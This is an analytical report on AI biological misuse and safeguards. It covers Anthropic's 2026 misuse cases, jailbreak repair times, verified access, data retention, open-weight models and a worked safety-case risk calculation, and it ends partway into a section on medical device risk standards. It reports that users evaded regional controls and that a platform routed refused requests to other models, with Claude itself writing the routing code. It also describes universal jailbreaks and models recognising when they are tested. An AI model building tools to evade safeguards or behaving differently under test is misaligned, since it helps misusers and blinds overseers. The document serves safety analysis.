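Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five investigations into biological research that could support weapons development. In all five, users got around controls meant to keep Claude out of countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions. It describes the people involved as working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm.

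In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more dangerous. The application suggested the work was civilian, but a military institute was to carry it out. Anthropic kept investigating after the block and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. The platform routed traffic through the United States to hide where it came from, and its developers had built a way to pass refused requests to a competitor's model.

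Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. Its customers were still reaching Claude through partners that didn't retain their data. Claude wrote much of the code for sending biology questions to more permissive models, because the operator had presented this as a way to deal with excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit write-ups of the chikungunya research, which described the changes to the virus as losses of function.

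In another case, a researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals, using only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic counts this as a partial success because it thinks stronger filters kept the researcher away from better models and the help was mostly clerical. That may be right, but the estimate of how much Claude helped is Anthropic's own. The safeguards also seem to have done much worse at detecting the researcher than at limiting the help, since the researcher got weeks of help with a project that Anthropic considers highly concerning.

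The third project concerned the family of viruses that includes smallpox. A reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. Its stated aim was to weaken a virus, and the classifiers allowed it, although Anthropic believes the same knowledge could help someone make a virus more dangerous. More than a dozen unrelated customers were using the reseller's account, so no one could infer a single person's intentions from its history.

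The last two projects used Claude to design or alter venoms and toxins, mostly with stated medical aims. The classifiers let nearly all of this through by design, since they mainly target known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. One researcher told Claude to keep the identities of the substances vague in progress reports. This is a warning sign, but it could have an innocent reason, such as commercial secrecy. Anthropic banned these accounts for evading its regional restrictions, so a researcher doing the same work from a permitted country might have kept access.

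Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably separate good intentions from bad ones in advanced biology, and that the strongest capabilities can be offered safely only to verified users. The cases support the claim about classifiers, but they are weaker evidence that verification would solve the problem, since at least some of the people involved were real scientists at credible institutions.

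### What the known cases leave out

Anthropic chose its examples from the most notable activity it had found, so they are not a representative sample. It could have found these five cases whether the platform had five serious misusers or 500. Detected users are also likely to be clumsier than undetected ones. Anthropic observes that openly malicious requests usually come from unsophisticated people.

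In a more systematic search, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for misuse. The search gives a rough sense of scale, but it covered only activity that Anthropic had already connected to those institutions.

None of the biological cases involved Fable or Mythos, possibly because their safeguards are stronger. But the disclosed cases run from December to August, and Fable 5 came out only on 9 June, was offline for much of its first month, and blocked almost all biology questions until August. The absence of cases is encouraging but doesn't show that the monitoring works.

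A developer with two separate ways of finding misuse could estimate how many malicious users it has missed. Suppose its monitor finds 40 malicious users, tips from other companies identify 30, and 12 people are on both lists. The tips identified 12 of the monitor's 40, or 30%. If they identified 30% of all malicious users, there must be about 100 in total. The two lists together contain 58 people, so about 42 are still undetected. This estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make someone more likely to be on the other. Clumsy attackers are probably easier for both methods to find, in which case the true number is higher.

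Outside research can provide such a second list. The Irish Times reports that University of Cambridge researchers found that militants from Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, including to design explosives. This non-biological case shows how one group can spread its work over five companies, each of which may see only a small part of it.

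In a strategy published in August, RAND (2026) proposes that companies, agencies and governments share warning signs of misuse. People trying to edit the chikungunya virus could already switch to another model when Claude refused, so a warning from Anthropic to the next company might have helped more than another improvement to Claude's filters.

### Repairing a safeguard

Once a developer knows that a safeguard has failed, it has to find the cause, then build and test a repair. The attacker can keep using the model in the meantime. Suppose an attacker needs 40 useful answers and gets two a day. If the developer takes five days to notice the jailbreak, two to diagnose it, six to repair it and two to retest, the attacker will have 30 answers when the repair takes effect, ten short of the goal. If the developer takes 30 days to notice, the attacker will have finished ten days earlier, so even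 an instant repair would be too late.

So a fast engineering team is valuable mainly against jailbreaks that are discovered quickly. Skipping the retest would save two days in this example, but the repair might stop only the exact version reported. FAR.AI's success with adapted versions of public attacks shows that the danger is real.

The times that companies have stated or achieved cover quite different things:

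| Event | Time | What happened in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 plan, many repairs | 1 to 10 days | Expected repair |
| Anthropic's 2025 plan, fundamental weakness | Weeks to months | Expected repair |
| Fable 5 cyber bypass, June 2026 | 18 days | Repair, outside testing and talks with the government |
| Fable 5 biology filters, summer 2026 | Several weeks | Planned retraining to reduce false alarms |
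| Chikungunya platform, May 2026 | Days | The banned operator regained access |

The work on Fable's biology filters is useful evidence of how long a careful change takes. Staff rewrote the rules that define harmful and harmless biology, consulted experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and tested the result. Anthropic could presumably move faster in an emergency, but would then have less time to check whether the new filter missed something else.

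Banning an account is also a kind of repair, though the chikungunya case shows that its effect can be brief. If an attacker needs three days to get a new account, a ban delays them by three days. Bans are still worthwhile because each one forces the attacker to create another identity and gives the developer another chance to recognise the same behaviour.

### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

When no repair is ready, a developer can withdraw the model. The best-known example is Claude Fable 5, which was unavailable for about 18 days in June 2026. Anthropic attributed this to a cybersecurity dispute, and nothing in its account suggests that biology was involved.

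Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The US government then learned that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

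Anthropic considered the bypass minor. It found that several weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flags more harmless coding requests. Government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

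The episode shows that a developer can cut off a hosted model very quickly, which is an important advantage. It is weaker evidence that a company would do so by choice, because the government forced the suspension and the company thought the underlying problem was small. The 18 days are also an imprecise measure of repair time, because the engineering took place alongside a negotiation.

A partial withdrawal would cost less, so a company might be more willing to use it. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and Anthropic could return to that setting during a biological emergency while customers outside biology kept using the model. If the jailbreak could also get past the wider filter, the developer might have to withdraw the model or restrict it to known users.

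Anthropic has proposed a severity scale to help decide how urgently to respond to a jailbreak. The rating depends on how much more the jailbreak lets a user do than existing tools allow, how many harmful tasks it unlocks, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can obtain it. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

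The scale makes sense for crimes that many people might commit, because a widely known jailbreak would do more damage, but it fits biology less well. A jailbreak that only one expert knows would score low on how easily others can obtain it, but one expert may be enough for a biological attack. Anthropic describes the scale as a work in progress, and a version for biology would need to give less weight to the number of potential users.

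Banning an account or repairing a safeguard can't take back the answers an attacker has already saved. In one case involving conventional weapons, Anthropic banned a group in Yemen that had used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets, but the group had already built a simulation toolkit that worked offline without Claude. If an attacker got similar help with biology, the developer could still tell the authorities what the attacker had learned, provided it had kept a record.

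### Verified users

Detection and repair work best when the developer knows who its users are. Under trusted access, an institution can vouch for a researcher, and the developer can ask what the work is for. If the researcher suddenly took an interest in a pathogen unrelated to that work, it would stand out. The developer could also suspend one user without disturbing millions of others.

Having fewer users makes false alarms much easier to handle. With 10,000 verified users, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag ten innocent people, and staff could call all of their institutions. Biologists would set off a biology monitor far more often than the general public, but even a 5% rate would produce 500 flags to check instead of 100,000.

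Companies now depend on such programmes for their most capable biology tools. Researchers can apply for advanced capabilities through a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* mentions a biology access programme that the company developed with the US government. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also vet users before giving them access to advanced capabilities.

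Dario Amodei argues that AI companies can build on the rules pharmaceutical companies already have for handling dangerous material, according to The Irish Times. Steph Guerra of RAND points to the systems that control access to human genome data while keeping it open to legitimate research. Drug regulators also restrict the distribution of some especially risky medicines. These comparisons suggest that verification is practical, but they don't show how well it would work against a well-credentialed scientist who intends harm.

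The main weakness of trusted access is a verified user who intends harm, because verified users get more capable help with fewer restrictions. A thief with a verified researcher's password would get the same help. Trusted access raises the chance of noticing misuse but also the possible harm from each case that goes unnoticed. It is safer overall only if vetting and monitoring reduce the number of successful misusers by a larger factor than the extra help increases the harm each one can do.

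### When the developer doesn't keep the data

Some companies and public bodies don't want an AI developer to store their conversations, which may contain legal advice, medical records or trade secrets. Under zero data retention, the developer doesn't keep these conversations. Filters can still block individual requests as they arrive, but investigators can't look back over weeks of activity or reconstruct what a suspect learned.

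From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required 30-day data retention for its Mythos-class models, which include Fable. After that it deletes the data automatically, unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Thirty days is much better than nothing, but it is short compared with a weapons project that lasts for months. If an attacker asked one suspicious question every five weeks, Anthropic would delete each question before the next one arrived, unless its safety systems had flagged it.

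Many regulated businesses found even this difficult to accept. On 1 September, Anthropic announced a compromise in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer stores the data in its own cloud account, and Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of activity for serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological capabilities. The systems send any flags to the customer, and no one at Anthropic has to review them. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*.

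This should work well when the customer is a bank and the misuser is a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen password, because the bank wants to stop them and its staff know what normal work looks like. It would work badly if the customer itself were the misuser. The chikungunya platform reached Claude through services that didn't retain data, and warning such an operator would only reveal what the monitor had noticed. Much therefore depends on how carefully Anthropic chooses eligible customers.

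The scheme also leaves bank employees, rather than biosecurity specialists, to judge a biological warning. They may not recognise a serious one, or may dismiss it to avoid trouble. Anthropic could reduce this risk by requiring customers to report certain flags to it.

Anthropic planned to introduce the new system in phases during the autumn. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no retention. Anthropic had introduced retention because it thought effective detection required it, so in the interim it accepted weaker detection to keep those customers.

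### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model can't see what users do with it or take it back, because anyone who downloads it can run it on their own computer. If testers find a flaw after release, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make an attacker install it.

The safeguards built into open-weight models also offer little protection. Guerra's team at RAND tested several of these models in 2026 and found their capabilities comparable to those of the leading closed models. Removing their refusal training was, in her words, "pretty trivial and low-cost", and within reach of many capable actors. A developer that releases such a model can't count refusals as a serious obstacle, so nearly all of its case that the release is safe must depend on what the model can do without them.

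OpenAI took this approach before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a well-resourced attacker might. The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its High threshold. The altered model was also at most slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

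This is the right kind of test for a release that nobody can reverse. But it gives only a lower bound on the model's potential, because another team might train the model better, and later techniques or tools may make it more useful. The comparison with existing open-weight models also assesses only marginal risk, and many small increases can add up. The result for gpt-oss is also weak evidence about the much more capable open-weight models of 2026.

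The main candidate for a more lasting safeguard is to remove dangerous knowledge from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch without documents about biological threats, then trying to teach them the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted training on up to 300 million tokens (fragments of text) of threat-related material, far more than earlier methods withstood. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

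The models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. The attacker would then have to find the information elsewhere, which may stop a novice but would be a smaller obstacle for an expert. The models were also small, and a more capable one might infer some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology. Filtering looks like a promising way to make misuse harder, but Guerra says it's unclear whether anyone will ever build tamper-proof safeguards.

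Even a closed model's abilities may end up in models without its safeguards. Other developers can collect its answers and train a model on them, which is called distillation. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI companies of doing this covertly and attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, whose Qwen family includes open-weight models. In Anthropic's own research, a distilled model could gain dangerous biological abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little biology. Anthropic has a commercial reason to emphasise this risk, and independent researchers would need to check the finding. If it is correct, a biology filter on the original model would do little to prevent the transfer of these abilities.

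When a model runs on an attacker's own computer, any warning has to come from elsewhere, such as an order for materials. RAND's August strategy contains nine measures, including safeguards for open models, wider screening of biological products and their buyers, and faster identification of attackers. RAND argues that restricting materials and information may be enough to stop an individual with few resources, while a state programme is more likely to respond to the risk of being caught. Some of the measures would take years to build. Several would also lose their effect if the United States acted alone, a serious limitation because people in any country can download the models.

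## Calculating the risk that remains

To estimate the risk that remains, a developer has to combine its estimate of what the unprotected model could do, the results of paid red-teamers' attacks on the safeguards, and its estimate of how quickly it can repair them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes the most explicit published method for doing this.

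The researchers came from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, the AI Security Institute and elsewhere. The Institute wanted a way to set thresholds on the results of safeguard tests. The researchers imagine a developer whose model could give attackers real help, so the developer can't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous. The developer has to show that, with safeguards, the model adds less expected harm than some limit, T.

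The method covers models that run on the developer's own servers. The attackers are novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The paper doesn't set a value for T, the risk limit. It suggests translating the risk levels in a company's policy into numbers, then aiming for a protected model that is no riskier than a less capable model without protection. A developer can therefore use the calculation to check whether it is under its limit, but not whether the limit is reasonable.

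### What goes into the calculation

The paper defines an attempt as a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts on the threat estimate how many attempts happen each year, how much damage a successful one does on average, and how long attackers are prepared to keep going. Some might give up after a month, while a few might continue for a year.

The experts then draw two curves showing how the chance of success rises with the time invested, one for attackers with no AI model and one for attackers with the unprotected model. They base the second curve partly on capability tests. Data for the no-model curve is scarce. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-team reports rarely measure what motivated people could do with conventional tools such as web search. Laboratory trials with an internet-only group do measure this, but only for a few tasks.

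The red team supplies the remaining input. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of an attack, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. They keep the set from the staff who build the safeguards. Each red-teamer tries to get the model to answer the requests, using any wording and in any order. A grader scores every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). The results give a curve for each red-teamer that plots time spent against requests answered.

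The curve's accuracy depends on the grading. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) set standards in advance for automated graders of biology answers, such as noticing when an edit had added or removed information. Graders from three model families all failed to meet the standards. A grader that misses real successes, as FAR.AI's sometimes did, makes the safeguards look stronger than they are.

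Account bans need separate treatment, because a red team that keeps losing its accounts has less time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them, but lets them continue and adds time to their scores. A different team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Some ways of getting past the checks would be illegal to test, so experts have to allow for them.

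Suppose a red-teamer gets 20 requests answered in 30 hours and would have lost four accounts in doing so. If a new account takes 15 hours to get, the developer adds 60 hours to replace the accounts, for a total of 90 hours for the 20 answers.

### From red-team hours to expected deaths

The risk is again attempts times harm times the chance of success, but the chance of success is now an average over the time attackers invest:

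R = a × D × Σ f(t)p(t)

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) is the share of attackers who invest time t, and p(t) is their chance of success. The paper uses an integral instead of a sum because attackers can invest any amount of time. The uplift in expected harm is:

U = R(safeguarded model) − R(no model)

The paper's equation for the no-model risk uses the success curve for the unprotected model. This looks like a misprint, because the paper defines a separate no-model curve for this purpose. The printed equation would compare the release with a world where everybody had the unprotected model, so releasing the model with almost any safeguard would appear to save lives. The example below uses the no-model curve.

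Safeguards enter the calculation by stretching the time an attacker needs:

p_safe(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafe(r/Q)

In this equation, r is the number of requests answered so far, Q is the number an attacker would make each day without safeguards, and E(r) is the total time spent getting past the safeguards. The attacker makes the same progress as without safeguards, but later. Suppose an attacker would make two requests a day without safeguards, and getting past the safeguards takes half a day per request. Without safeguards, 60 answers take 30 days. Getting past the safeguards adds another 30 days, which doubles the time needed.

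Now suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 10 attempts a year and that a success kills 1,000 people. Of the attackers, 60% invest one month, 30% invest three months and 10% invest a year. Without the model, their chances of success are 0, 0.001 and 0.01, so the baseline risk is:

10 × 1,000 × (0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01) = 13 expected deaths a year

The other scenarios use the same formula with different chances of success:

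| Scenario | 1 month | 3 months | 12 months | Expected deaths a year | Above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 13 | 0 |
| Unprotected model | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 92 | 79 |
| Safeguards double the time needed | 0.0005 | 0.004 | 0.025 | 40 | 27 |
| Safeguards quadruple the time needed | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 13 | 0 |

If safeguards double the time needed, somebody who invests a year gets only as far as they would have in six months with the unprotected model. If safeguards quadruple it, a year gets them only as far as three months would have, which is why 0.01 appears in both places. With a limit of 20 extra deaths a year, safeguards that double the time fail, even though they prevent more than half of the deaths. Safeguards that quadruple it pass, because they bring the risk back to the baseline.

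The time doubled in this example because the attacker had to spend extra time on every request. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker spends that time once, to find the jailbreak, and can then ask as many questions as they like. If finding it takes several hours, as it did for the AI Security Institute's experts, an attacker who plans to spend a year loses almost no time and the risk stays close to 92.

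Safeguards that take hours to defeat therefore barely reduce the risk in this model, unless the developer keeps forcing attackers to start again. If the developer closed every jailbreak within a day and attackers needed a full day to find the next one, they would spend a day on evasion for each day of progress, and the time needed would double. The paper's imaginary developer retrains its filters on known jailbreaks every 24 hours, which is faster than most of the repairs real companies have described.

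The average delay can also be misleading. Suppose two-thirds of attackers find a jailbreak at once and lose no time, while the other third need four times as long. The average attacker needs twice as long, as in the third row of the table, but the expected deaths are two-thirds of 92 plus one-third of 13, or about 66 a year instead of 40. The paper avoids this mistake by letting evasion time vary between attackers, so it needs a curve for each red-teamer and not just an average.

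### When safeguards suddenly fail

The calculation so far assumes that the safeguards work as well after release as they did in testing. Clymer and colleagues also simulated what happens if a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working altogether.

In the simulation, attackers begin at random times. Until the jailbreak appears, their chance of success follows the curve for the protected model. Each attacker then keeps the progress they have made and continues at full speed from the matching point on the unprotected model's curve. Suppose safeguards double the time needed. An attacker six months into an attempt has got as far as they would have in three months without safeguards. If the safeguards fail at that point and the attacker works for another six months, they reach the nine-month point on the unprotected model's curve. Their chance of success might then be about 0.04,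 compared with 0.025 if the safeguards had held.

Over many runs of the simulation, the yearly rate of expected harm took three months to pass the limit. Even with a perfect jailbreak, most attackers still had months of work to do. The imaginary developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month, so under those settings it would act in time, either by improving the safeguards or, if that failed, by restricting access to the model.

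The three months begin when the jailbreak appears, but the one-month deadline begins when the developer learns that the risk is heading past the limit. The developer therefore has about two months to notice, which may not be enough if people share the jailbreak privately.

The delay also depends on how far below the limit the risk starts. If the limit is 20 extra deaths a year and the safeguards leave 19, the risk will pass the limit almost immediately, but it will take longer if the safeguards hold the risk at the baseline. A developer can't assume the three-month result applies to its own safeguards without running the simulation on its figures.

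The published outline of the code also seems to contain an error. After the jailbreak, it adds an attacker's earlier chance of success to a new figure that already includes it. If the program the researchers ran did the same, it overstated the risk after the jailbreak, and the true delay would be somewhat longer than three months.

### The argument as a safety case

The calculation is one part of a larger argument, which Clymer and colleagues set out as a safety case. Its conclusion is that the protected model doesn't raise the risk above the limit. This depends on three main claims, which are that the developer has studied the only route by which the model could raise the risk that far, that the risk along that route will stay below the limit while the safeguards and policies are in place, and that the safeguards and policies will stay in place.

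The full list of supporting claims shows how much the developer has to establish:

| Claim | Evidence in the example |
|---|---|
| The model could exceed the limit only by helping novices along the route studied | Experts' reading of capability tests |
| The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month | Its written policies |
| The test requests are like those a real attacker would make | Experts' judgement |
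| The safeguards in the test are no more effective than those in the released product | A comparison of the two, and experts' judgement of the one difference |
| Red-teamers are more skilled than novices, and at least as well equipped and motivated | Hiring, pay and access to resources |
| The model behaves the same way in tests as in use | Argument that deception is unlikely |
| The time cost of bans isn't overstated | Separate ban test, adjusted by experts |
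| The uplift calculation doesn't understate current risk | Experts' judgement |
| The simulation doesn't understate the risk after a failure | Experts' judgement |
| The risk forecast for the next month is below the limit | The calculation |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Written policies, and no outsider likely to remove them |

The main advantage of this format is that a reviewer can challenge each of these claims separately. If somebody shows that the red-teamers were badly paid, for example, readers can see which claim is weaker and which later results depend on it. In the paper, the red-teaming contractors earn a bonus for doing more damage to the safety case, hold no shares in the company, and lose their place if they do much worse than the others.

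Several of the other claims have much weaker support. The paper repeatedly relies on experts' judgement, so what looks like a long list of independent evidence may be the opinions of the same few people. The evidence that the developer will act within a month is its promise to do so. Drills or a record of past repairs would be better evidence, and the paper recommends practising before release.

The claim that safeguards will stay in place is about whether an outsider might remove them, but the developer is more likely to weaken them. Anthropic greatly loosened Fable 5's biology filters two months after releasing the model. It may have had good reasons, but a safety case written for the original filters would no longer have applied.

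The calculation also covers only novices, which is a serious limitation. The biological cases that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 involved working scientists, who know more and may need less help. A developer would need separate calculations for scientists and for each further route to harm. It would then have to add the results together, because three routes that each add 15 deaths a year would each stay under a limit of 20 but would add 45 in total.

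The evidence that the model behaves normally during testing is weaker than it was in 2025, when the paper argued that models didn't appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. By July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) described AI behaviour that undermines human control, such as a model recognising that it is being tested, as a major challenge for safety testing in practice.

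The paper's second argument is that a model is unlikely to have goals that would make it secretly help novices build weapons. This still seems reasonable, but it means that even a safety case about safeguards depends partly on what the model can't or won't do by itself. The AI Security Institute expects the same of most such safety cases.

### Testing the six assumptions

The uplift calculation makes six assumptions:

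- Novices can succeed only by spending at least two weeks.
- The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
- Attempts are independent.
- The model affects risk only by changing the time an attempt takes.
- Attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards.
- Attackers want a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

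Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make them all conservative, so that any error would overstate the risk. This is easy for the number of attempts, because the developer can choose a high figure, but much harder for some of the others.

In the equation, assuming that an attacker needs more answers a day makes the safeguards look better. The paper recommends using an upper bound for this number to be cautious, which makes sense when testing repairs because it lets red-teamers get more answers from each jailbreak before the developer fixes it. In the equation, it has the opposite effect. If getting past the safeguards takes half a day per request, an attacker who needs two answers a day takes twice as long as before. If the developer assumes six a day without changing the success curves, the attacker appears to take four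 times as long. The estimate then falls from 40 deaths to 13, which is low enough to pass a release that should have been over the limit.

The assumption that attackers make the same requests is also too favourable to the developer. Taken literally, the equation can put the risk from a heavily protected model below the baseline. If safeguards made everything take eight times as long, the example would give about 4 deaths a year instead of 13. No attacker has to use a model that slows them down, so the result should never fall below the baseline.

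Even when the calculated risk is exactly at the baseline, the true risk may be higher, because an attacker can choose to use the model only for the questions where it saves the most time and look up everything else. To allow for this, red-teamers would have to try to save as much time as possible on the whole project and be free to stop using the model whenever it slowed them down.

#### Attackers who learn from each other

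If attackers share jailbreaks, their attempts aren't independent. Expected deaths can still be added up across attacks, but sharing changes each attacker's chance of success. A red-team curve that measures people working alone will overestimate the time needed by somebody who can copy a working method.

If there is a 10% chance each year that a universal jailbreak becomes public and works for the whole year, the safeguards that quadruple the time needed would leave expected deaths at 13 in a year without such a jailbreak and 92 in a year with one. The average would be about 21 a year, which is 8 above the baseline and within the limit of 20 added deaths. If the chance of a jailbreak were above about 25%, the average increase would exceed that limit. Nearly all the added risk falls in the years with a jailbreak, which the average does not show.

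The method partly accounts for public jailbreaks by letting red-teamers search for them, and even buy them, for as long as the model is available. The simulation also shows the effect of a shared jailbreak. But this assumes that the jailbreak doesn't encourage anyone new to attempt misuse, which seems doubtful if it is widely reported.

#### Time as the only channel

A model could also increase the number of attempts or make a successful attack worse. In the example, safeguards that quadruple the time needed bring the uplift to zero. But if hearing about the model led people to make 15 attempts a year instead of 10, there would still be 19.5 expected deaths, 6.5 above the baseline. At 26 attempts a year, the release would exceed the limit.

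Other risk models allow for this. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) lets AI change the number of attackers and the damage per attack as well as the chance of success. In a cyber example worked through by Anterola and colleagues, all the added harm comes from extra attacks that AI makes possible. They assume that AI draws low-skilled people to the most difficult attacks and that most of these people fail, which lowers the success rate for those attacks. A developer that looked only at this rate could conclude that AI had reduced the risk while the harm was rising. The figures are illustrative guesses, and cyberattacks are far more common than biological ones, but the same could happen in biology.

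Clymer and colleagues' formula could easily allow the number of attempts to differ with and without the model, but a red team can't measure that difference.

Attackers may also change how much time they are willing to invest. A novice who would have given up after a month might carry on for three if the model kept making the project seem achievable. Safeguards could instead discourage people early, so this error could make the estimated risk too high or too low.

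#### Estimates of events nobody has seen

The most serious problem is that the result depends on experts' estimates. In the example, a model with safeguards that double the time needed adds 27 deaths a year, which exceeds the limit. If there were five attempts a year instead of ten, it would add 13.5, which is within the limit. Experts could easily disagree that much about the number of attempts.

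Realistic disagreements are probably much larger. Suppose one expert thinks there are 2 attempts a year and that a success would kill 100 people, while another thinks there are 50 attempts a year and that a success would kill 10,000. With the same success curves, the first would estimate about half an extra death a year and the second 1,350. Red-teamers measure the safeguards, so more red-teaming wouldn't resolve a disagreement about attackers.

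The estimates also depend heavily on a small share of very persistent attackers. In the baseline, the 10% of attackers who spend a year on the attempt account for 10 of the 13 deaths. An expert who mistakenly put that share at 5% would underestimate the baseline risk by almost 40%.

### Is a rough calculation better than none?

Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and warn developers to be cautious when a safety case depends strongly on its details. They also say red-team curves are hard to extend beyond the period tested, which is one reason they recommend continuous testing. But they think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none.

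A committee that decides whether safeguards are sufficient is already making assumptions about how many attackers there are and how persistent they will be. Writing these assumptions down lets other people object to them and shows which ones matter, so researchers can spend their time on those.

The fraction of risk that safeguards remove is also more reliable than the final number of deaths. In the example, doubling the time needed cuts the deaths the model adds from 79 to 27, or by about two-thirds. That fraction doesn't depend on the number of attempts or the deaths per success, because both cancel out. It does depend on the success curves and on how long attackers persist, but a developer could use it to compare two sets of safeguards without knowing how common attackers are.

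The calculation can also start from a limit on harm and work out how much safeguards must reduce exposure to stay below it. Anterola and colleagues do this for cyberattacks. For a very capable model, they calculate that keeping harm below $1 billion a year would require cutting exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would create. In the example here, the limit is 20 and the unprotected model adds 79, so safeguards can leave no more than about a quarter of the added risk.

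Anterola and colleagues account for safeguards more simply, but with less evidence. Their exposure factor combines who can get access, how capable the model remains, how quickly attackers can use it, and how often detection fails, plus an allowance for leaks. For a public model with safety filters, the factor ranges from 0.45 to 0.60, depending on the attacker. They describe these values as uncited guesses that auditors should check. Clymer and colleagues at least derive the effect of safeguards from tests.

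The case against a rough model is that people may trust its answer more than they should, even if somebody has adjusted the inputs to get under the limit. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* raises a similar worry that asking researchers to build an argument for safety may encourage motivated reasoning. In it, Joshua Clymer says he expects most of the value of safety cases to come from making researchers think more clearly.

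Choosing cautious values for everything isn't a complete answer either. In the example, a developer using the figures from the expert with the higher estimates would estimate 1,350 extra deaths a year, and even much better safeguards might not be judged good enough. Clymer and colleagues worry that using such estimates would be "crying wolf" and would burden companies unnecessarily.

Somebody also has to take responsibility for the release decision. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), developers in other safety-critical industries have to document everything they did about the residual risk, and a "risk owner" decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. In Clymer and colleagues' example, nobody has this role, and the model passes if the estimated risk is below the limit. But when the inputs are this uncertain, somebody has to decide whether to trust the estimate.

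As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a substantial extension of the method or a release decision that uses it. Bengio and colleagues cite the paper but still list practical thresholds for unacceptable biological risk as a research priority. Mahato measures how safeguards change scores on biology tests and explicitly makes no claim about real-world risk.

Companies may be doing similar calculations privately. Outsiders can't tell, for example, whether OpenAI's estimates of biological risk use a method like this one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored another company 10% on whether it used and published risk models, because its framework described none.

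### Harms that need few answers or little time

The method works best when an attacker needs many answers over several months. Each answer then adds to the effort of evading the safeguards, and the developer has time to respond when something goes wrong. The calculation is little reassurance if the attacker needs only a few answers or can get them quickly.

Suppose an experienced scientist has already solved most of the problems in a year-long project and needs only three answers from the model. If the safeguards add two days per answer, they delay the scientist by six days. The red team's curve might still make the safeguards look excellent, because it covers the full list of requests, which takes hundreds of hours to answer. The developer would have to know which few answers mattered most and measure how long it takes to get those.

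A long list of possible routes creates a similar problem, because the test requests may miss the route an attacker chooses. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or especially close to harmless work. If red-teamers can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with the rest. The developer would need evidence that the chosen tasks are the easiest, and in biology, filters have the most trouble with requests that are close to harmless work.

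The speed of an attack is an even bigger difficulty. If a universal jailbreak let somebody cause mass casualties within days, a one-month repair period would be useless. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases open.

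## How medical device regulators judge and record residual risk

Most medical device makers follow ISO 14971, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for managing product risks, whose current edition is *Medical devices* (2019). The standard requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but lets them choose the level, as the EU's Code of Practice does for AI developers. It does set the order of the steps, and it requires manufacturers to keep a file in which someone else can check each one.

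### From a hazard to a decision

In ISO's terms, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is one that exposes people to a hazard. The insulin in an insulin pump is a hazard because too much can kill. A software fault that delivers too much while the patient is asleep creates a hazardous situation, and the harm might be brain damage or death.

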